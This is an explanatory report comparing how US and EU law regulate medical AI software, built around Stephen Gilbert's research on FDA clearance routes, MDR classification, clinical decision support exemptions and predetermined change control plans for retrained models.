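# Stephen Gilbert's comparisons of EU and US regulation of medical AI

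## Two routes to market: FDA clearance and EU conformity assessment

In both the United States and the European Union, software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Most such products need an outside assessment before they go on sale. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, does the assessing. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies do most of it under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. Both systems were designed around physical products that change slowly. Machine learning is hard to fit into them because a program that learns its behaviour from data can change whenever its maker retrains it. Since 2021, Stephen Gilbert has compared how the two systems handle this, mostly with co-authors.

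Gilbert has been Professor of Medical Device Regulatory Science at TU Dresden since February 2022. He studies how regulators test and oversee medical products, and his doctorate, from Leeds, is in computational physiology and imaging informatics. His previous job was director of clinical trials and clinical regulatory evaluation at Ada Health, a medical AI company in Berlin, according to TU Dresden's *Stephen Gilbert becomes a second member of the faculty* (2026). Ada Health is also the first of the seven affiliations listed on Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, and three of the other six are companies too. In an interview with ICU Management & Practice (2023), he disclosed that he still advised Ada Health and held share options in it. Such companies have a direct stake in how regulators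 treat medical software, so the connection is relevant when he writes that European rules hold developers back.

### The American route

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Makers in every class must meet legal requirements called general controls, including registering the business, listing the product, running a quality system and reporting adverse events. The class determines what a maker must submit before sale. Most AI devices so far have been in class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

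The usual route for class II devices is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on the US market, and argues that the new product is substantially equivalent to it in intended use, technological characteristics and performance. Where the technology differs, the maker has to show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. This route rarely requires a clinical trial showing that the product improves patient outcomes.

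If a novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA assesses the device on its own merits. If the agency grants the request, it creates a new classification regulation and product code, and later devices can use this one as a predicate for their own clearance. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* gives median review times for 952 AI devices of 134 days for 510(k) applications, 264 for De Novo requests and 349 for premarket approvals.

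### The European route

The MDR has no counterpart to 510(k) clearance. A manufacturer has to show through a conformity assessment that its device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Gilbert, lists the main elements of the assessment: a risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III), risk and quality management, clinical evaluation, technical documentation and surveillance after sale.

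Software's class depends mainly on Rule 11 in the MDR's classification annex. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if a decision based on that information could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I, which includes very little diagnostic AI.

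In the EU, the maker of an ordinary class I program can declare conformity itself, but from class IIa upwards it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state. The maker applies to the notified body and pays it. The notified body audits the quality system, examines the technical file and the clinical evaluation, and issues the certificate if it is satisfied. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it throughout the EU. National authorities police the market.

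Li and colleagues see gaps in how this scheme handles AI. The MDR's risk classes focus on physical harm to a patient, but a model trained on unrepresentative data may cause harm that is visible only across a whole population. They also read the MDR as not requiring a device to explain its output to the user, as long as the device is safe and performs as intended.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a second set of EU rules. It classifies the risk of AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An AI device that needs assessment by a notified body under the MDR counts as high-risk. The Act does not replace the MDR, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS*, so makers must satisfy both.

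Gilbert gave an industry audience in Munich a rule of thumb for this in January 2025, which Clinical Trials Arena reported. Software that uses machine learning and sits in class IIa or higher is "definitely" under the Act, and software below that is almost certainly not. He expected "more of the same", since the maker can use the same notified body and the main novelty is a heavier emphasis on data transparency. The date he gave for most devices, 2 August 2027, no longer holds. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and otherwise to August 2028, the date that matters for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deal behind that amendment also aimed to remove double regulation, according to Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification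 du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*

### One X-ray tool on both routes

HealthPNX is a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026, with Gilbert as last author) reports that the program appears in both the FDA's database and EUDAMED, the EU's device database.

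In the US, a tool with such a narrow task belongs in class II, and HealthPNX went through the 510(k) route. On this route, the maker names an earlier product with a comparable intended use and tests its own software, typically on archived X-rays with known diagnoses. The FDA then compares the two products and decides whether to clear the new one.

In the EU, the same program comes under Rule 11 because doctors use its findings to make a diagnosis. Freyer and colleagues put narrow tools of this type in class IIa or IIb, depending on the harm a missed finding could cause. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a maker who wants the lower class would have to argue that a radiologist reads every image anyway and that the software only changes the order. The notified body then checks the file against the MDR's requirements, without comparing the device to a predicate. From August 2028, the assessment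 is also due to cover the AI Act's requirements, such as those on how the maker chose and checked its training images.

Much of the test data could be the same in both files. What differs is the standard of comparison and who applies it.

### Does "rule-based" against "principle-based" hold?

Freyer and colleagues write that the US framework is often defined as rule-based and centralised, and the EU and UK frameworks as principle-based and decentralised. They take these labels from a 2024 article by Biasin and Kamenjašević on the cybersecurity of AI-based devices, a narrower subject than market access.

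"Centralised" and "decentralised" describe well who decides, since the US has one FDA and the EU has many notified bodies. The distinction is not absolute, though. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* mentions imaging software that is eligible for review by accredited third parties, although the FDA still makes the final decision. EU law is itself centralised, since the MDR applies directly in every member state.

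The other pair of labels is much less well supported. It has some basis, because each De Novo grant produces a regulation for one specific type of device, while the MDR's safety requirements are general and cover everything from plasters to pacemakers. But the MDR's Rule 11 is a fairly rigid rule. For changes to algorithms, Afdideh and colleagues draw almost the opposite contrast, noting that the MDR and the AI Act are binding law while the FDA's guidance on pre-authorised changes is not. Gilbert's earlier work does not fit the labels either. In 2021 he and his colleagues wrote that both frameworks rely heavily on guidelines and harmonised norms, and two years later he and his co-authors chiefly admired the FDA's flexibility.

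### Gilbert's verdict on the institutions

Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues (2023) express that admiration most fully in *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, which drew on publicly funded British workshops about regulation after Brexit. They credit the FDA with being a single body whose remit covers regulatory science as well as product approval. It has a research plan and four associated centres of excellence at universities. It tends to move from discussion paper to draft guidance to final guidance, consulting along the way, and to have its IT systems running before the laws that depend on them take effect. They also approve of enforcement discretion, the FDA's practice since 2013 of not enforcing device requirements on many lower-risk digital products, though they note that it has caused some controversy. They advise makers who benefit from it to build to device standards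 anyway, since the policy may change.

Gilbert and colleagues had reservations, however, about the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, which began in 2017. The FDA tried assessing a company's "culture of quality" and chose nine firms to take part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson. The researchers thought the selection favoured large corporations too heavily, since small and medium-sized firms produce many of the innovations. They also note that the nine participants yielded few devices to study, and that the FDA concluded in 2022 that a new approach of this kind would need new legislation.

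Their account of the EU is mostly about capacity. The MDR raised the requirements on manufacturers before there were enough notified bodies to check them or IT systems to support them, and developers of new products waited, generally "through no fault of their own". The authors trace the stricter law to real failures, including recalls of implants and illegal conduct in implant manufacture, and do not treat it as a mistake in itself. They describe a pendulum in which scandal leads to tight rules, which lead to shortages and then to pressure for loosening. Transitional rules now let some older devices stay on sale until the end of 2028, but this did not directly help new AI products.

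A deeper complaint is that no central EU body for medical devices has a research remit. The European Medicines Agency has one for drugs but only a very limited role in devices, and notified bodies have no part in making policy. Nobody is therefore well placed to run a regulatory sandbox, a temporary trial in which developers and regulators test a new approach together. The authors proposed an EU expert panel for AI devices as a partial remedy. They preferred flexible guidance under the MDR to new legislation, and feared that the AI Act would repeat the MDR's capacity problems. Gilbert's "more of the same" remark in Munich was much calmer, though by then the Act was law and he was advising companies on how to adapt to it.

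Gilbert was blunter when speaking for himself in the ICU Management & Practice interview. He said the US programme has the balance "approximately right", referring chiefly to where the FDA draws the line between decision software that counts as a device and software that does not. He said Europe has "a very complicated governing structure" with many member states. Notified bodies are sometimes too busy to answer questions quickly, and the new rules deliberately restrict the feedback they may give. He thought the problem could be solved and attributed it to a lack of will and suitable systems. The 2021 paper had already described market fragmentation and a lack of harmonisation in the EU, but these points came from a study by Jarman and colleagues.

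The shortage of notified bodies was well documented by 2023, including in the EU's own position papers. The evidence that companies had begun to seek US approval first is weaker, and Gilbert and his co-authors call it anecdotal. They also judged the US to be at less risk of regulatory failure from inadequate resourcing, but by 2025 Gilbert was writing, with Dai and Mathias, about "haphazard cuts at the FDA".

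### What 510(k) clearance rests on

Gilbert has said little about 510(k) itself. In a 2021 paper, he and his colleagues mentioned it in part of one sentence, citing other researchers' findings that many machine-learning tools had reached the US market by this route and that any specific clinical evidence their makers supplied was exclusively retrospective, meaning it came from data already collected. They also noted in that sentence that the FDA kept no public record of such devices, though it now does. They went on to ask for smarter regulation of higher-risk and adaptive products in the EU, the US and elsewhere, but did not call for an end to the predicate system.

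The route looks even more dominant in the latest figures. Alshahrani (2026) analysed the FDA's list, as updated on 4 September 2026, in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Route | Entries on the FDA list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |
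| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

Each entry on the FDA's list is an authorisation, not always a separate product. After merging successive versions of the same product, Alshahrani counted 1,195 devices. The FDA also warns that the list is incomplete. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants created product codes under which the agency later cleared 181 further submissions through 510(k).

A high share of 510(k) clearances does not by itself show whether the devices work, and the evidence behind them looks thin. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* review of 691 cleared devices, Lin and colleagues found that only 1.6% cited data from randomised trials, fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes, and makers had recalled 5.8%. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, relays some of these figures in its *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The review relied on public summaries, so some makers may have given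 the FDA more evidence than the public can see, but hospitals deciding whether to buy these tools have little other evidence to rely on.

Other scholars criticise the American route more sharply than Gilbert does. Muehlematter and colleagues, whose work Alshahrani cites, found that many AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace their chain of predicates back to products without AI. In *The illusion of safety*, Abulibdeh, Celi and Sejdić (2025) argue that many authorised tools lack a clear demonstration of clinical benefit, and that the public documents often omit how the maker tested the product and on whom. They also object to the FDA's reliance on non-binding guidance for transparency and fairness, though Gilbert and his co-authors had counted much the same flexibility among the agency's strengths.

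## Clinical decision support: when software counts as a device

A maker needs clearance or a certificate only if its product is a medical device. Clinical decision support (CDS) software matches information about a patient with medical knowledge to help someone make a clinical decision. The term covers everything from a warning that two drugs interact to a program that proposes a diagnosis. US law excludes some of these tools from its definition of a device, while EU law has no equivalent exemption.

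### The four criteria in US law

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The agency's current reading of the Act is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. A CDS function escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
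2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

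Under the rule on images and signals, much medical AI is automatically a device. HealthPNX reads X-rays, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its results. But the FDA (2026) treats a radiologist's written report as medical information, so a program that works only from the report can still qualify for the exemption. Similarly, a single laboratory blood sugar result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes it is a device.

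Software that advises patients or their caregivers does not qualify for the exemption, because the statute exempts only recommendations to a health care professional. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. This limit fits the criterion of independent review, since a user needs training to check the advice and overrule it. The FDA can still exercise enforcement discretion for low-risk consumer products.

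### The EU's treatment of CDS

Freyer and colleagues write that CDS has a clear medical purpose and therefore comes under the MDR, usually in class IIa or higher when it is for intensive care. Vrijlandt, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective*, read Rule 11 as assigning CDS in general to class IIa or higher. They discuss three tools for suspected bacterial infections in children. One, the Feverkidstool, estimates a feverish child's risk of serious infection and was certified as a class IIa device in 2024. Another, NeoPInS, helps doctors decide when a newborn can safely stop antibiotics, and needs a CE mark as an app but not as a paper flowchart.

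The same researchers point out that the MDR classifies a tool by its purpose, regardless of how directive its advice is. A risk score and an instruction to stop treatment can therefore end up in the same class, whereas in the US that difference can decide whether the software is a device. They add that the MDR does not regulate whether makers disclose their algorithms, and that certification does not confirm a tool's scientific validity. US law offers an exemption to makers who are open about the basis of the advice, but a European maker needs the certificate regardless. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires makers to be transparent with the hospitals that use them.

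### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and on 29 January it reissued the new text with a minor correction. The four criteria are in the statute and stayed the same. The FDA changed how it interprets them and what it intends to enforce.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Device | Still a device, but under enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |
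| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | General statement deleted; some scores now under enforcement discretion |
| Time-critical decisions | Device | Device |
| Information about a patient | What clinicians normally discuss | Also less commonly discussed information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail that suits the user |

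The FDA's examples show how narrow the new tolerance is. The tolerance covers a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. The same program stays under full oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic data without established relevance. Two FDA lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), note in their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the examples don't make clear how long the prediction period must be.

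Tools under enforcement discretion are still legally devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute or defined how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger add that the agency can later end its enforcement discretion. The FDA's 2026 list of devices also omits software that identifies patients with a possible opioid addiction from their records, which was on the 2022 list, so the status of such software is in doubt. Zack and Skryabin's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* (2026) still advises treating overdose-risk models as devices unless their makers redesign them to be transparent, reviewable and non-directive.

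Very little changed in practice for software that supports urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA held that time-critical software failed the criteria on both recommendations and independent review. It has since removed urgency from most of its explanation of what counts as a recommendation, but it still holds that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. Failing one criterion is enough to make the software a device.

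The FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, although Gilbert and his co-authors had seen its habit of consulting on drafts before issuing final guidance as one of its strengths in 2023. According to the National Law Review, the agency had defended some of the stricter positions only a year before the changes, when it denied a petition against the 2022 guidance.

Freyer and colleagues published their intensive-care paper in March 2026, more than ten weeks after the new guidance, but they cite the 2022 version when describing US law. They write that AI systems in intensive care often fail the criteria by giving a specific diagnosis or supporting time-critical decisions. Their point about time-critical decisions still holds, but the FDA will now tolerate some specific diagnoses. Gilbert's remark in 2023 that the US had the balance "approximately right" also referred to the stricter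 2022 version, so it does not amount to approval of the current one.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a delay of hours matters. A typical predictor for intensive care analyses a patient's laboratory results and vital signs and alerts staff when the risk rises. The FDA lists such software as a device in both versions of its guidance, even when the software uses only the medical record. Sepsis ImmunoScore, which predicts sepsis from record data, is in the FDA's database. Freyer and colleagues put it in the same risk classes as HealthPNX, so it is regulated similarly in the EU and US, and its maker needs an outside assessment in both.

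The Epic Sepsis Model shows why the assessment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software, and hundreds of US hospitals used it without any FDA review. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they chose, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. An FDA review would have required Epic to submit evidence of the model's performance before selling it, though that would not have guaranteed a better model.

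### Glass Health

Glass Health is a commercial tool that uses a large language model (LLM) to suggest diagnoses and treatment plans to clinicians. Freyer and colleagues write that it would be a medical device "at least in the EU" and lacks the necessary approval. They reason that the tool supports diagnosis and treatment, and that the EU has no exemption for professional users. This is their own interpretation, not a regulator's decision. They support it with two earlier papers that Freyer and Gilbert co-wrote, and they acknowledge that they did not analyse the regulatory position of marketed products in depth.

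They call the American position on such tools less clear. Software that uses symptoms and laboratory values typed in by a clinician does not analyse images or signals. A list of possible diagnoses counts as a recommendation, and since January the FDA has also tolerated a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Use in emergencies would make the tool a device, so the maker would have to exclude emergencies from the intended use. The remaining question is whether the clinician can independently review the basis of the advice.

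### Can a clinician check an LLM's reasons?

Xu (2026), of Capital Medical University in Beijing, argues in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that LLMs fail this test. The exemption assumes that a clinician has real access to the reasoning behind the advice. In Xu's account, an LLM produces its answer by calculating probabilities for one fragment of text after another, and nobody can turn that calculation into a chain of reasons a doctor could inspect. If the doctor asks for an explanation, the model generates it in the same way, and it may not match what actually produced the answer. Citations do not solve the problem, because the model may invent a source or cite a real one that does not support the claim. A single confident answer can also hide the model's uncertainty.

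Xu illustrates this with an invented case. An 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs the blood thinner apixaban. The prescribing information recommends a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet two of three conditions on age, weight and kidney function. This patient meets all three. The model recommends 5 mg and cites guideline text that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

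The argument is strongest if "basis" means the process that produced the answer. One of the FDA's own examples supports this reading: the agency counts a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram as a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced its recommendations. But the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies, along with the sources and the relevant facts about the patient, rather than a record of every calculation. This suggests that the basis is the evidence for the advice, in which case a doctor could have caught the apixaban error by opening the prescribing information. Zack and Skryabin favour LLM tools of roughly this kind, which check a plan against a protocol and must cite their sources.

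A tool therefore has a reasonable case for exemption if it links each recommendation to a guideline the doctor can open, but a poor one if it offers only its own explanation. Xu's warning about misleading citations applies in both cases, because the safeguard works only if doctors have time to read what the tool cites. The FDA names no LLM in its examples. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency has since received hundreds of comments on generative AI in medical devices, and the American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight.

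### Gottlieb's case for a wider exemption

Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, thinks the device rules are too broad. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), he argues that the 2022 guidance could keep useful tools out of electronic health records. He thinks AI is most valuable there because it can draw on the whole record and show its results where doctors already work. He expects vendors to leave AI out if adding it could get the record system classified as a device, as many already had with simpler analytical features. He cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating doctors, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He blames this partly on doctors having to open it in a separate portal.

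Gilbert's fear that one AI feature could make an entire record system a device looks exaggerated. The 2022 guidance already provided for products that mix device and non-device functions. A tool could also combine several kinds of data and still be exempt, since one of the FDA's exempt examples used a kidney patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics. The incentive he describes is more plausible, because even one device function brings costs and delay.

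Gottlieb wanted the FDA to return to the policy of his tenure and judge a tool by how it presents its analysis. Software that informs clinicians without making autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions could be sold without premarket review if it met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then use data from clinical practice to check that the software improved decisions. Freyer and colleagues list his call for a wider exemption among several possible reforms, without singling it out for support.

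In 2026 he made a separate proposal for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he wants Congress to create a framework that neither treats these models as commercial devices nor leaves them unregulated. The three experts RAPS interviewed support the plan, but they are too few to show wider opinion. The EU already has rules for devices that hospitals make themselves. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a health institution can use its own device without a CE mark if, among other conditions, it meets the relevant safety requirements and no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients as well.

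Others fear the FDA has already loosened its rules too much. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) of the University of Maryland School of Medicine expect many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without FDA vetting, including tools that probably needed it under the old policy. They do not think explaining the output is enough to make a tool safe, because safety also depends on how much the tool tells the doctor and in what form. A long list of possible diagnoses may lead to needless tests, while a short list may leave out the right one. They want trials that track doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, but researchers would depend on companies to share the data voluntarily. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, worry about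 risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

Gottlieb had paired lighter review before sale with checks afterwards. The FDA has adopted only part of this approach. For tools under enforcement discretion, its guidance does not replace the device requirements with a duty to monitor. In the EU, as Vrijlandt and colleagues note, makers of CDS must keep monitoring and reporting on its performance and safety once it is in use.

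## Changing an algorithm after approval

Monitoring may show that a model has become less accurate, or that it would do better with more data. The maker can retrain it, but the retrained model is no longer the version that the FDA or a notified body assessed. In their 2021 paper on algorithm change protocols, Gilbert and colleagues asked whether such changes should require a full reassessment, which generally takes many months, or whether regulators could find a faster but still robust method.

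A learning algorithm is a procedure that finds patterns in data, such as X-rays that doctors have labelled. Running it produces a model, which makes predictions about new patients. If the maker runs the same algorithm on more data, it gets a different model, which may miss different cases. This is usually called changing the algorithm, although the learning algorithm stays the same.

Rules designed for products whose clinical behaviour stays the same make devices easy to trace and oversee, but they prevent rapid change. Gilbert and colleagues considered this a minor problem for manufacturers who retrain a model occasionally, but a major one for models that learn from patients in near real time.

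They also thought the usual checks were poorly suited to retraining. Software testing can confirm that the code is correct, but poor data can still make the model fail. Clinical follow-up typically takes months or years to gather enough patients. One of their examples was the Epic Sepsis Model, which its developers built using 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. They argued that periodic updates based on monitoring would greatly improve safety. That is plausible, but the study they cited tested the existing model rather than a retrained one.

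### From change protocol to change control plan

The FDA proposed its first design in April 2019 and developed it in an action plan in January 2021. A maker would submit its device with a "pre-specification" of the changes it might make later and an "algorithm change protocol" explaining step by step how it would make and check them. Together, the two documents formed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Once the FDA had accepted the plan, the maker could make those changes without a new submission.

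The agency promised draft guidance in 2021 but published it only in April 2023. By then Congress had written such plans into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in a section added in December 2022. The final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency issued a new version on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's 2025 version, under the same title, keeps the plan's three parts and applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval:

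- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change. It also covers how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria that each change has to meet.
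- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the effect of all the changes together.

In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific, testable changes. Typical examples are better accuracy after retraining and compatibility with more scanners. No change may take the device outside its intended use. If a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. The maker can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

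A maker that departs from its plan would generally be selling an illegal device, and changing the plan normally requires a new submission. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one retrained later under the plan. The retrained version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Why Gilbert and his colleagues backed the plan

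In 2021, Gilbert and colleagues started from the premise that patients lose out when a model cannot improve, then argued that the FDA's plan changes less than it seems to. The agency still decides in advance what clinical behaviour is acceptable, but it approves a range instead of a single version. Anything outside the range goes back through normal review. In their abstract, they call this approach a "much-needed paradigm shift", but in the body of the paper they write that if it is one, "it is a small one". The second description fits their argument better, because the plan looks safe largely because it keeps advance approval and normal review.

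They concluded that the approach was "rational and proportionate" and would keep patients safe, provided the regulator was sufficiently involved in overseeing data on how the device performed in real use and in judging those data against the plan. This condition matters a great deal because tests before release can't fully show how a new version will perform in hospitals that supplied none of the test data.

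The FDA's guidance only partly meets the condition. The maker should describe how it will monitor the device, and the law allows the agency to require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. But the maker does most of the day-to-day monitoring of performance data and keeps the test results for each update in its own records. The FDA expects a summary of past updates in the maker's next submission, but does not intend to review their adequacy again.

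The FDA's general system for reporting harm is a poor substitute. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study by Babic and colleagues that examined 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices and found the system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. A gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so it does not appear in the reports.

### The complaint about the EU

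The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 contained a similar idea. A "substantial modification" would require a new conformity assessment, but a change to a learning system would not count as substantial if the maker had determined it in advance and the original assessment had covered it. Gilbert and colleagues objected that the draft implied a change protocol without naming it or specifying its contents. The MDR gave no guidance either, since it did not mention machine learning.

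Gilbert and his co-authors put part of the blame on the Commission's consultation. The FDA had asked for comments on a detailed proposal for medical software, whereas the Commission had consulted on a broad white paper about high-risk AI of every kind. They feared that vague rules would lead to uneven oversight, and that some makers would find the EU too burdensome to enter, so patients there would get new tools late or not at all. They offered no cases in which this had already happened.

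Nor did they think the EU could simply copy the FDA. Drawing on work by Cohen and colleagues, they named three areas in which it needed its own solutions:

- **Data protection.** Updating a model raises questions under EU data protection rules.
- **Monitoring.** The EU had a less established system for tracking how devices perform in real use.
- **Public values.** Public perceptions of AI, and stated community values about its role, differ from those in the US.

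The paper develops these points very little. Only monitoring gets a further comment, that a planned EU database of high-risk AI systems might help.

They looked to the Medical Device Coordination Group, which publishes EU guidance on the MDR, for the missing detail. COCIR, a European trade association, had suggested adding change protocols to the international standard for medical software. Gilbert and colleagues supported this but did not want to rely on it, because standards take a long time to develop and a narrow group of experts usually writes them.

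### EU law in December 2026

The MDR still has no explicit provision for PCCPs. According to Freyer and colleagues, a manufacturer manages changes through its quality system, but the notified body reassesses substantial changes, such as those affecting the device's safety or intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as in the 2021 draft, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not trigger a new assessment if the maker determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. It is less clear how far this helps a maker whose model is fixed in use and retrained in-house. Such retraining may also be exempt, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment. Even then, the maker avoids only the AI Act's reassessment and still has to follow the MDR's rules on changes.

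Afdideh and colleagues (October 2026) conclude that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the PCCP and that "substantial modification" remains ambiguous. They add that the Medical Device Coordination Group has begun to issue joint guidance with the EU's AI Board. Gilbert and his co-authors had wanted the Coordination Group to act, but the specific guidance they asked for is still missing.

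The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to August 2028, which delays even this partial answer. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

### The proposed MDR revision

The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise the MDR comes much closer to what the 2021 paper asked for. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a maker can introduce without prior notification, those it can introduce without prior approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan. The proposal is not limited to AI, though Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical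 devices regulation* notes that people have long discussed such plans for AI devices.

This would give the plans an explicit place in EU device law, which they now lack, but would not by itself settle what a plan must contain or how good the evidence has to be. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) notes that the amendment changes Annex VII, which sets requirements for notified bodies. These bodies would first have to update their own procedures or their contracts with makers, so any relief might come late. If each notified body wrote its own criteria, the uneven oversight that worried Gilbert and his co-authors could continue.

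The same proposal would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category, according to the trade publication Medical Device Network. Article 43(4) applies to high-risk systems, so makers would presumably rely on the MDR's plans instead.

None of this is law yet, so the 2021 complaint still applies. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a final text.

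### One retrained X-ray tool

An invented example shows what the difference means for a maker. A tool flags chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax. In its original test, it found 465 of 500 cases, a sensitivity of 93%. The maker expects to collect more images and submits this plan to the FDA with the device:

| Part of the plan | What the maker proposes |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain once a year on new X-rays from the same types of machine |
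| Test data | 500 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 1,500 without, from hospitals that supplied no training images |
| Floor for sensitivity | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90% |
| Other criterion | No increase in false alarms |
| Release | Same version for every hospital, with new labelling and a notice to users |
| Main risk | Better results on average but worse results for some groups of patients |

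A year later, the retrained model finds 475 of the 500 cases, or 95%, with no more false alarms than before. The confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of test images, has a lower end of about 93%, so the model passes. If it had found only 455 cases, its measured sensitivity of 91% would still be above the floor, but it would have failed because the lower end of the interval would be about 88%, below the floor.

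Under the FDA's rules, a maker with the plan records the results, updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new model without a new submission. It would need a new submission to make the tool detect a second condition as well, because that change is not in the plan. The FDA gives a similar example of a program that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays and is changed to detect pneumothorax too.

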